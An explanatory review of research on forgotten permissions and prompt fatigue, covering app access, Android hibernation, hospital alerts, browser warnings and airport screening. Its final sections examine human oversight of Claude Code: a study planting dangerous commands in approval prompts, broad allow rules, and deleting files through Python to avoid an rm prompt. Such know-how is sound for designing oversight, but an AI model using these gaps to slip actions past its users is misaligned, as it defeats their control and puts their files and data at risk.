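Firms that sell AI agents have some of the same incentives. If an owner pays a flat monthly fee and forgets about the agent, the vendor collects the fee and spends almost nothing on computing. If the vendor charges by use, it gains when the agent keeps working, even on a daily summary that the owner stopped reading months ago. Under a flat fee, the vendor would instead save money if that summary stopped. Standing permissions can raise use under either pricing model, since an agent that doesn't have to stop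 and ask gets more done.

Agent vendors also have reasons to care about neglected permissions. They could lose customers or be sued after a serious accident, and owners who expect to forget about a permission may refuse to connect an account. The newspaper's results suggest that permissions that expire automatically could attract some of those owners. But the vendor would lose some usage immediately, while the benefits would arrive slowly and be harder to measure.

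For digital services, Einav and colleagues suggest requiring active renewal only when an account has been dormant for some time, which would spare regular users the extra prompts. Dormancy is harder to define for an agent, because it may run every day without its owner checking on it. A vendor would have to track when the owner last opened the agent's results or settings, and ask for renewal after a long enough gap.

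## App permissions that are granted once and forgotten

Unlike a subscription, an app permission costs nothing, so no charge on a card statement reminds users that they granted it. One participant in Balash, Wu and colleagues' *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) found that a photo-printing app they no longer used could still see their photos.

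Some of the evidence on such permissions comes from people's actual settings, and some from surveys. Settings data show who changed something, but they don't distinguish owners who looked and were content from those who never looked, as with the Swedish pension funds. Researchers can ask people in surveys whether they looked, but people misremember.

### Who changes a privacy default

In 2005, Gross and Acquisti studied the Facebook profiles of more than 4,000 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Only 0.06% of the students, or two or three people, had restricted who could see their profile, according to Alashwali and Cranor's *Privacy Perceptions and Behaviors of Google Personal Account Holders in Saudi Arabia* (2024). Yet about 88% of the profiles showed a birth date and 40% a phone number, according to Kayes and Iamnitchi's *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks*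 (2015).

Kayes and Iamnitchi also cite a 2008 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in which more than 99% of Twitter users had kept the default setting, leaving their name, location, website, biography and list of followers visible. This figure is harder to interpret than the Facebook one because many people joined Twitter to be read by strangers, so the default may have suited them. But there is evidence that social networks' defaults are almost always more open than users would like.

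People later made more use of the settings that hide a profile from other users, but Alashwali and Cranor report that settings that control what a company itself collects still get little use. One reason may be that an over-shared profile can lead to an awkward conversation with a colleague, while a company's log of a user's searches usually has no effect that the user can see.

According to Alashwali and Cranor, Google's sign-up page put the settings for these logs behind a "More options" link. The same panel had a box for "occasional reminders about these settings", unticked by default. Google therefore offered reminders only to people who had already gone looking for the settings.

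In August 2021, the two researchers interviewed 30 Google account holders in Saudi Arabia and had them open their accounts and read out three settings. Google saved web and app activity by default, and 28 of the 30 had left this on. The result for YouTube history was the same. Location history was off by default, and 20 had it off.

Ten people had a setting that differed from the protective default, compared with two for each of the permissive defaults. This may be because apps and websites prompt people to turn location on, but nothing prompts them to turn search history off. Google may also have used different defaults when some of the older accounts were opened.

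Of the 30 participants, 11 said they had used these controls. Six of the 11 said they had turned location history off, although it was already off by default. The researchers couldn't tell whether the default had once been different or the participants were confused. Among the 18 who said they had never used the controls, some didn't know about them or lacked the time, and one was afraid of breaking something: "Leave it as it is as long as the email is working". The sample is too small, and too closely tied to one university, to give a reliable rate for all Google users.

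Larger surveys also suggest low use. *Users' Activity Logs* (Alashwali, 2026) reports that 36% of participants in a 2021 study by Farke and colleagues had visited My Activity, the page where Google shows people what it has saved about them. The page had existed for about five years, so if first visits were spread evenly, about 7% of users made their first visit each year. Repeat visits would raise the yearly review rate, but the survey figure doesn't include them.

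Alashwali also cites a survey of people with Google and Amazon smart speakers. Fewer than half knew that the companies kept their voice recordings permanently, and of those who knew they could delete recordings, 68% had never done so. Not knowing about a control is therefore only part of the reason people don't use it.

### Outside apps with access to a Google account

A Google user can let an outside app read or change their calendar, email, contacts or files. This standing permission is much like the one an owner gives an AI agent when connecting it to an inbox. Balash and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users in March and April 2021 about whether they had ever granted such access. The 214 participants who returned for a second survey installed a browser extension that read the list of apps linked to their account.

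People's answers often didn't match their accounts. Of the 95 people who answered "no" or "unsure" in the first survey and returned for the second, 52 had at least one linked app. Someone who doesn't remember granting access has no reason to review it.

Of the 214 people, 143 (67%) had at least one linked app. Those 143 had a median of three, and one person had 49. Half of the linked apps had had access for more than 142 days, and the oldest link was almost seven years old.

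Of these 143 people, 56% said they rarely reviewed which apps had access, 24% said they never did, and 18% said they did so monthly or yearly. Balash and colleagues warn that participants may have described themselves as more careful than they are. The true share who review their linked apps at least once a year may therefore be below 18%, although some who answered "rarely" could have looked within the year.

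The second survey showed each person up to three of their own linked apps: the newest, the oldest and one picked at random. A third of the people with linked apps could not recall authorising at least one of those shown. About half had not known that at least one of these apps had access to their account data. Several had deleted an app from their phone and wrongly assumed that this ended its access to their Google account.

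After looking at their apps, 43% of people wanted to remove at least one. But they wanted to keep 76% of the oldest apps, and about half had used their oldest app within the past week. The age of a permission is a poor guide to whether the user still wants it. Recent use was a much better guide. After allowing for other factors, the odds that a person wanted to remove an app were 83% lower if they had used it in the past month.

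About half of the 214 respondents said they would change a setting after the survey, and 71% said they would review their apps again in six months. The study had no follow-up to check whether they did. Since four in five had rarely or never reviewed their apps before, many of these plans were probably never carried out.

About 95% of participants wanted an email reminder to review their apps at least once a year, and 53% agreed that apps should ask for approval each time they access the account. Under that rule, an app that syncs a calendar every few minutes would send hundreds of requests a day, and probably few of those who agreed would have liked that.

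People may prefer to delegate the review of their permissions. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, showed 116 people in the United States storyboards of nine imagined AI agents for managing privacy. The three they ranked highest all dealt with data that users had already shared, and acted partly or wholly on their own. Such an agent would need access to many of a person's accounts, so its owner would have another powerful standing permission to remember.

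### Showing people what their apps have done

In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when people see how apps have used their permissions. Between May and July 2014, 23 Android users took part in a 22-day field study on their own phones. For the first week, software on the phones only recorded how often apps used certain data. At the start of the second week, the researchers sent a message introducing a permission manager, a screen where users could block an app's access to particular kinds of data. During the last eight days, the phones also showed one full-screen message a day.

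Each message, which the researchers call a nudge, covered location, contacts, calendar or call logs. It gave the number of apps that had accessed the data, the total number of accesses, and the names of three of the apps. The user could open the permission manager, see a fuller report, or choose to keep sharing.

In the final phase, 22 of the 23 participants opened the permission manager at least once, and 16 restricted at least one permission. Fourteen participants (about 60%, or 58% in the paper's abstract) restricted one within ten minutes of opening the manager from a nudge. One participant, after learning that apps had used his location 4,182 times, said, "It felt like I'm being followed by my own phone." He blocked the weather app that accessed his location most, then deleted it.

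The 95% doesn't show that nudges work better than a simple announcement, because 22 of 23 participants had also opened the manager in the second week, before the first nudge. Fifteen people restricted a total of 272 permissions that week. But interest faded quickly, with 39% of participants opening the manager on day 10 and between 4% and 22% on the days that followed. The nudges revived interest and led to 95 of the 122 restrictions in the final phase. Five people who had restricted nothing in the second week restricted permissions once the nudges began.

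The nudges may also have been losing their effect. Each participant was due to see a nudge about each kind of data twice, four days apart. The researchers could compare 41 first nudges with 41 second ones. People opened the permission manager after 23 of the first nudges but only 11 of the second. They chose to keep sharing after 5 of the first and 12 of the second, and ignored 13 of the first and 18 of the second.

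The fall may reflect habituation, or people may have already made up their minds, since preferences rarely change in four days. Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest the second explanation, but say that whether nudges stay effective over time is still an open question. The choice to keep sharing is also ambiguous, because some participants used it to dismiss a message that arrived while they were at work.

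Over eight days, 53 of 125 nudges led people to open the permission manager, and only 17 (14%) led to a restriction. The participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study and received $30, so a similar message would probably get less attention from ordinary users. Still, the experiment shows that people will restrict a good deal of access when they see specific numbers about their own phone. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a message telling its owner that the agent had opened 2,300 emails that month, including 140 from their doctor.

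### How Android removes permissions from unused apps

Android, Google's phone operating system, can remove an app's permissions without waiting for the owner to review them if the owner hasn't used the app for a few months. This feature is on by default for apps built for Android 11 or later.

The lapse covers "runtime" permissions, such as camera access, which an app has to request with an on-screen prompt. According to Android Developers' *App hibernation*, it has the same effect as the owner choosing "Deny" in the settings. On Android 12 and later, the system also puts newer apps into "hibernation", where they can't run background jobs or receive push notifications, and deletes their temporary files.

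An app counts as used when someone opens it, taps one of its notifications or interacts with its widget (a small panel on the home screen), but not when they dismiss a notification. It also counts as used when another app uses part of it, as happens with keyboards and password managers. An app that only runs scheduled jobs or sets alarms still counts as unused, according to Android Developers.

Some apps are exempt, including those in a work profile, certain phone carrier apps, and those without a launcher icon. Others can ask the owner for an exemption if they do most of their work in the background. Examples from Android Developers include an app that reports family members' locations and one that communicates with a smart TV. The app can open the right settings page, but the owner has to turn off the switch.

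Android notifies the owner of which apps it has put into hibernation. Opening an app ends its hibernation, but its permissions stay off until the owner grants them again. Android doesn't restore jobs and alerts the app had scheduled before hibernation, so the app has to reschedule them.

Google introduced the permission reset in Android 11 and in December 2021 began extending it to phones running Android 6 to 10. Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced the extension in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*. According to Android Open Source Project documentation, the average user's phone has more than 50 installed apps, many of which go unused for long periods. The announcement includes no estimate of how many permissions Android would remove. The share that owners later grant again would be even more useful, because it would indicate how often the system removes permissions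 people still want.

Android's hibernation rule can cause problems with apps that people may not open for months but still need in an emergency. In the blog post *Android 12*, a user objects that a taxi app unused for 90 days may need to be set up again when their car has broken down. Android's designers meant hibernation to leave an app's main data intact, so having to register again may be a fault in particular apps. Rave Mobile Safety's *Android App Hibernation* warns that hibernation affects the company's safety app and that the app can't turn it off by itself.

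These are only two complaints about a feature on billions of phones, so they provide little evidence of how common such problems are. For most apps, the owner can restore a mistakenly removed permission with a few taps. That inconvenience seems justified, because the feature closes access that few owners would have gone back to check.

### A forgotten agent may be busy every day

The Android rule works because forgotten apps usually go unused, but an agent may still be reading its owner's inbox every hour after the owner has forgotten about it.

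If an agent's phone app did nothing except run scheduled jobs, Android would treat it as unused and remove its permissions. But an agent that other apps call on would count as in use even if its owner never opened it. Agents that work mainly in the background also have a reason to request an exemption, and an owner who grants one turns off this protection for as long as the exemption lasts.

Much of an agent's access may lie outside the phone. An agent that runs on a company's servers can reach an inbox through a link to the owner's Google account. Some participants in Balash and colleagues' study discovered that deleting an app from a phone doesn't end this kind of link, so resetting the app's phone permissions wouldn't end it either.

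Balash and colleagues propose that Google let account access lapse too, if the app has not been used recently or has not recently made an API call (an automated request for data). Facebook adopted a related policy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz had collected data on millions of users and their friends. Access now expires periodically, and users must then authorise the app again. A rule based on API calls would never end the access of an AI agent that checks an inbox every hour, because its own activity would keep renewing its permission. A fixed time limit, like those for bank-data consents, would end that access however active the agent was.

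Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* describes how the browser removes a website's permission to send notifications if the user hasn't interacted with the site recently. Chrome targets sites that send many notifications and get very little response, so a site's own activity doesn't preserve its permission. Users can review these removals and restore the permission in Safety Hub, a settings page in the browser.

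In 2014, Apple's iOS 8 began asking iPhone users from time to time whether an app could keep using their location in the background, as Almuhimedi and colleagues note. These prompts alert users to activity they might not otherwise notice, but if they tap "allow" without thinking, the access continues.

An agent vendor that adapted Chrome's rule would have to apply it to each permission separately. An owner who reads the agent's summary every morning may still have forgotten that the agent can spend $50 without asking. If reading the summary renewed every permission, the spending permission would never lapse.

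Mistakenly removing a permission would also do more harm with an agent than with a phone app. An owner may ignore an agent for months because it pays the electricity bill correctly, and would learn that its permission had lapsed only when a late-payment notice arrived. The vendor could send a warning beforehand, but the owner might miss it among many other notifications. Google found that users interact with fewer than 1% of the notifications that websites send through Chrome.

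## Hospital alerts and security warnings that people learn to dismiss

Savers, subscribers and phone users neglect old arrangements partly because nothing reminds them to check. Doctors, by contrast, get software prompts for decisions all day. Hospitals have recorded doctors' responses for decades, and those records are among the best sources on how people respond when prompted to review something.

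### What an override means

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the system compares the order with the patient's record. If the patient is allergic to the drug, or already takes another drug that reacts badly with it, the system shows an alert. In the system that Davis (2005) describes in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, the doctor can then go ahead, change the order, cancel it or ask for more laboratory tests. Going ahead despite the alert is called an override.

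Doctors override most alerts. An influential 2006 review put the share at between 49% and 96%, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). More recent figures are at the high end of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

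Many of those overrides were probably correct. The Saudi doctors' most common reason, given in 33% of cases, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. In another 27%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. A doctor who orders both drugs and then watches the patient closely has not ignored the alert, though some doctors may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

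Alerts are often wrong or irrelevant. Reviewers for *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) checked 382 alerts against patients' medical records and judged only 28, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. They had chosen drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the relevant share of all alerts may well be higher.

The override rate is a poor measure of how many real problems a doctor catches. Suppose that 7 of every 100 alerts matter. A doctor who accepts only those seven overrides 93% of alerts and catches every real problem. A doctor who accepts seven at random also overrides 93%, but catches only about 7% of the real problems on average.

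### Too many alerts, or the same one again

Ancker and colleagues wanted to know whether clinicians dismiss alerts because they are overloaded, with too much to process and too many uninformative alerts, or because they have become habituated to them.

One study used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%.

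Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which are reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no more likely to dismiss reminders than the others.

If each additional reminder caused a 30% drop in the acceptance rate, however many came before it, the number accepted per visit would be proportional to n × 0.7^(n−1), where n is the number of reminders. Acceptances would peak at three reminders, and six would produce about as many as one. The clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2 per visit. But the study was observational, and clinicians who get many reminders may differ in other ways from those who get few.

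Repeated alerts are also less likely to be informative. If clinicians had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88% of its repeats, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. Some of this is good judgement, because a doctor who has already decided that two drugs are safe for a patient to take together learns nothing from seeing the alert again.

The evidence for habituation was weaker. Of six new reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. However, these clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year and may have stopped paying much attention to them before the new reminders arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for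 a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

People also dismiss alerts because of when they appear. The reminders in New York generally appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described quickly dismissing alerts at that moment, because they had opened the record to do something else. An agent's approval prompt at least relates to the agent's next action, but it can still interrupt an owner who is busy with another task.

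### Removing alerts and blocking orders

The obvious remedy is to show fewer alerts. In one hospital project cited by Ancker and colleagues, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. This doubled the share they accepted, but it doesn't prove that they became more attentive. If pharmacists accept 7 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will accept 7 of 50, or 14%, without changing their behaviour. They still benefit from fewer interruptions.

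Hospitals can also sort alerts into tiers, so that only the most dangerous combinations interrupt the doctor. Other hospitals require a written reason for overriding a severe alert, or use machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular doctor tends to ignore. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), single-site studies have shown that each of these is feasible. That is thin evidence for such an old problem. Suppressing alerts based on a doctor's past responses is also dangerous, because a careless doctor would train the system to stop warning them.

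A hospital can instead make an alert very hard to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. The alert warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking both makes bleeding much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, the trial used a "nearly hard stop" that blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. For the control group, the hospitals kept their usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened.

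Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts in the blocked group, compared with 13.5% in the control group. An order counted as dropped if the clinician did not re-enter it within ten minutes. But after six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients in the blocked group had needed one of the drugs and received it late, though none of them came to harm.

There were 194 alerts in the blocked group, so the block led clinicians to drop about 85 more orders than the control rate would predict, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment. The trial measured orders rather than serious bleeds, so it can't show whether the block prevented enough bleeds to justify the delays. The ethics board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the block was so obviously better that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

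An agent that stops to wait for its owner's approval carries the same risk. The risk may be worse for the owner, because the doctors were at the computer when the block appeared, while an agent's owner may not see a request for days.

### Browser warnings that most people obey

Computer security researchers long believed that people ignore warnings whatever the warnings look like. Laboratory studies supported this belief, and more than half of participants typically clicked through the warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this belief by recording how people responded to 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings during real browsing, mostly in May and June 2013.

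Malware warnings appear before a site that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings before one that may steal passwords. The third type, SSL warnings, appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's operator has set up its security certificate incorrectly. The share of warnings that people clicked through was as follows.

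| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back from at least three-quarters of malware and phishing warnings. Nearly all of these warnings were correct, they filled the whole page, and people usually lost little by turning back. Hospital alerts, by contrast, are frequently irrelevant, and following one means changing a treatment the doctor has already chosen. People do not inevitably ignore warnings if the warnings are accurate and the safe choice is easy.

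Users clicked through Chrome's SSL warning far more often than Firefox's, perhaps partly because the browsers handled repeat visits differently. By default, Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site's certificate, whereas Chrome showed the warning on every visit. In an example from Akhawe and Felt, someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same choices. The repeated warnings may also have taught Chrome users to pay less attention.

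Chrome also blocked some important sites outright if their certificates failed, so its count left out warnings that people would probably have obeyed. This could explain up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. Firefox's warning looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that its appearance was the main cause of the gap.

Extra clicks didn't seem to deter people. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users went ahead more often. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning, and 84% of users who made the first two also made the third. People seem to decide once and then click whatever they have to, so asking users to confirm an agent's request a second time may add little protection.

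Users also showed signs of habituation. Chrome users clicked through the most common kind of SSL error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for an expired certificate, and they did it faster. Almost half of those who went ahead decided within 1.5 seconds. Only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings led to a click on "Help me understand", so almost nobody will probably read important details that a designer puts behind a link.

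Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. The Linux users may have felt more confident in their computers' security, or just been curious.

The sample included only people who had agreed to share usage data, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that such people are less cautious than average. If so, the true click-through rates are even lower. The laboratory studies probably also overstated click-through. In one of them, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Experiments in which people supervise a pretend agent could have the same bias.

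### Three weeks of the same warning

Akhawe and Felt's data show what millions of people did, but they don't follow individuals over time. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that followed the same people over time.

In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed, for example by turning red, shaking or growing larger.

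Activity in brain regions that process images fell as the warnings repeated, and people's eyes settled on fewer points. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline over the week. Attention fell more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed.

A scanner can't show whether people act on a warning, so the second experiment took place on the participants' own phones. For three weeks, 102 students used an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Each weekday they had to install and rank three apps. They were told to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos, and they had passed a quiz on which permissions these were. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

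At the start, participants refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warning always looked the same refused only 55%, even though they knew the rule and could lose course credit for breaking it. Those whose warning changed appearance refused 76%.

In the researchers' statistical model, each fixed warning a participant had already seen cut the odds of refusing the next risky app by about 2.7%. Over the roughly 71 warnings in three weeks, that compounds to a reduction of about 85%. Each changing warning cut the odds by about 1.2%. Participants regained some of their caution after a day without warnings.

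Learning may explain some of the decline. The apps were safe, so students who installed one that looked risky would have seen nothing bad happen. Owners of mostly reliable agents may also learn to expect no harm. It is unclear whether changing the appearance of warnings would still help after a year, when people would be familiar with the variations.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. The three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* found that people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different response. An agent that sends its owner an update after every task could therefore weaken the owner's response to an important warning, especially if both arrive in the same style.

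### False bombs in real luggage

Airport screeners, who read X-ray images of luggage, have an even harder job because real bombs and guns are extremely rare, and people are more likely to miss a target that seldom appears. Many airports plant fake bombs and guns to counter this.

In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system also tells screeners when they have missed a planted threat.

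Unlike hospitals and browser makers, the airport can measure the catch rate directly, because it knows which threats are planted and can count the misses. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested this measure with 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

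Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing the covert tests. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, lower than their average on planted images, so the planted-image scores probably overstate their ability somewhat.

One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found visible flaws in about one image in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect was small. They estimate that without badly aligned images, screeners at the airport they studied would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

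How much the planted images improve attention is less certain. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the stock of images. The study had no comparison group working without planted threats.

Measuring one person also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. That is enough for a first indication, but a score with consequences for someone's job should reach at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images depending on the period. At this airport, threats were planted in 2.9% of bags, so a screener has to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 of them. An owner who answered ten approval prompts a day,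 with false ones planted at the same rate, would need almost a year to see 100 false ones.

An agent's vendor could plant more false requests, but each one takes up the owner's time and contributes to habituation. Owners might also mistake a real warning for a test. Conversely, airport screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that nothing was planted. Airports run covert tests partly to prevent this.

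The technique works at airports largely because of how screeners are managed and regulated. They are selected, trained and certified, and they know that the system records their scores. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. The rules also limit continuous image viewing to 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute break or a different task, according to CASRA (2023), a Swiss research centre for security screening. CASRA's own field study suggests that 30 to 40 minutes would be feasible if screeners could stop early when their concentration fades.

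The owner of a household agent has no supervisor, and a vendor can't send a customer for retraining. Owners who found the tests annoying could turn them off or switch to another agent. Programmers who supervise coding agents at work are closer to screeners because they are paid and trained. Researchers have already planted a dangerous command in a coding study to see who would catch it.

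## How people answer approval prompts from coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A command is a line of text that can start a program, delete a folder or send data over the internet, so the agent may show an approval prompt before running one. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the prompt for running a project's tests shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and a question about whether the user wants to proceed.

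"Yes" allows the command once. "No" stops the agent, unless the user adds a comment explaining the refusal, in which case the agent continues and takes the comment into account. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule that, in this example, allows every command starting with `npm test` in all later sessions in the same project. Some prompts also offer to switch the session to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Users can also start Claude Code in a bypass mode that skips nearly all prompts and checks, but Anthropic advises them to do so only in an isolated environment where the agent can't cause damage.

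Claude Code showed approval prompts by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Anthropic says new terminal sessions on current versions start in auto mode on every plan. Most of the evidence on how people answer the prompts comes from before that change or soon after it.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic hired them through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they would be evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The researchers changed only the text, so nothing dangerous ran.

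Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The model reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. But fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the misses. If everyone had caught dangerous commands at the early rate, the number caught would have risen from 143 to about 179, and more than 870 testers would still have approved one.

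The students in Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment did far better at first than the coding testers, but they knew exactly which permissions to refuse. The coding testers didn't, and probably few of them expected the agent to propose anything harmful. Users who don't know what to look for may do little better when rested than when tired.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't damage their own files. As in the laboratory studies of browser warnings, some may have clicked through because they felt safe. Programmers working on their own projects would probably catch more than 13.6%, but the study doesn't measure the difference.

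Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was defending its decision to remove most prompts. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's other claim, that auto mode stops attacks hidden in material the agent reads. He also notes that the model reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

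A small independent experiment found a higher catch rate. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an imaginary office agent. With a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests, a catch rate of 45%. But half of the requests were unsafe, and judging them was the volunteers' only task. People, including airport screeners, tend to miss a target more often when it is rare. The coding study is closer to an owner's situation because it had one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

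Hossain and colleagues also varied what the prompt showed. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor report.csv, a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't spot the problem from a conventional prompt.

Unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 43% when the prompt gave the action's exact details, and to 33% when it added the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. They fell to 24% when the prompt used the same facts to state what the action would do, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance, since only 20 volunteers saw each version. Volunteers shown the consequences also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% compared with 92%.

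The most informative prompt took a median of 33 seconds to answer, twice as long as the conventional one. At that pace, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour. Informative prompts therefore seem most useful when an agent asks only a few times a day.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves out

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. The rate may have risen because users became less careful, or because the agent made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

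A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, just as frequent overrides of drug alerts don't prove that doctors are. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous command and approves the rest still approves 99.9% of prompts.

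Another figure from Anthropic makes the 97% look more like habit. Claude Code can write a plan for the user to approve before it changes any code, and users reject 39% of these plans. The same users evidently read some of what the agent shows them.

But many rejections of plans are ordinary edits, because a user who wants to change one step does so by choosing "No, keep planning". A plan can also be wrong in many more ways than a command like `npm test`. Plans describe the work in terms the user understands, and they usually arrive while the user is still thinking about the task. The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't show how many bad commands they approve.

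### Rules that cover almost anything

Users who tire of prompts can save allow rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had saved one for shell commands, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

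Many of these rules are extremely broad. For example, `python:*` lets the agent run any command that begins with `python`, so it can run any Python program, including one it has just written. Such a program could delete the user's home folder or upload their passwords.

Requiring approval for one command can miss other ways of doing the same thing. A user might require the agent to ask before using `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but a Python program can delete the same files without it, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The user would see no prompt for that deletion.

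Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules like `python:*`, which it considers equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a saved rule. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone with a saved rule has in effect allowed any shell command; if they cover only those with a saved rule, about a quarter of all active users have.

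According to Anthropic, many users set up such rules for convenience while approving actions by hand. A rule that lets a user avoid answering the same prompt repeatedly stays in the settings file after the project is finished. The user can list the saved rules by typing `/permissions`, but ordinary work doesn't require it. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules without deleting them, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who returns to Manual mode to be more careful may therefore reactivate a forgotten rule that lets the agent run any Python program.

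### Watching the agent and stepping in

Some users let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's February 2026 usage data, experienced Claude Code users let the agent run more often than new users did, and also interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole.

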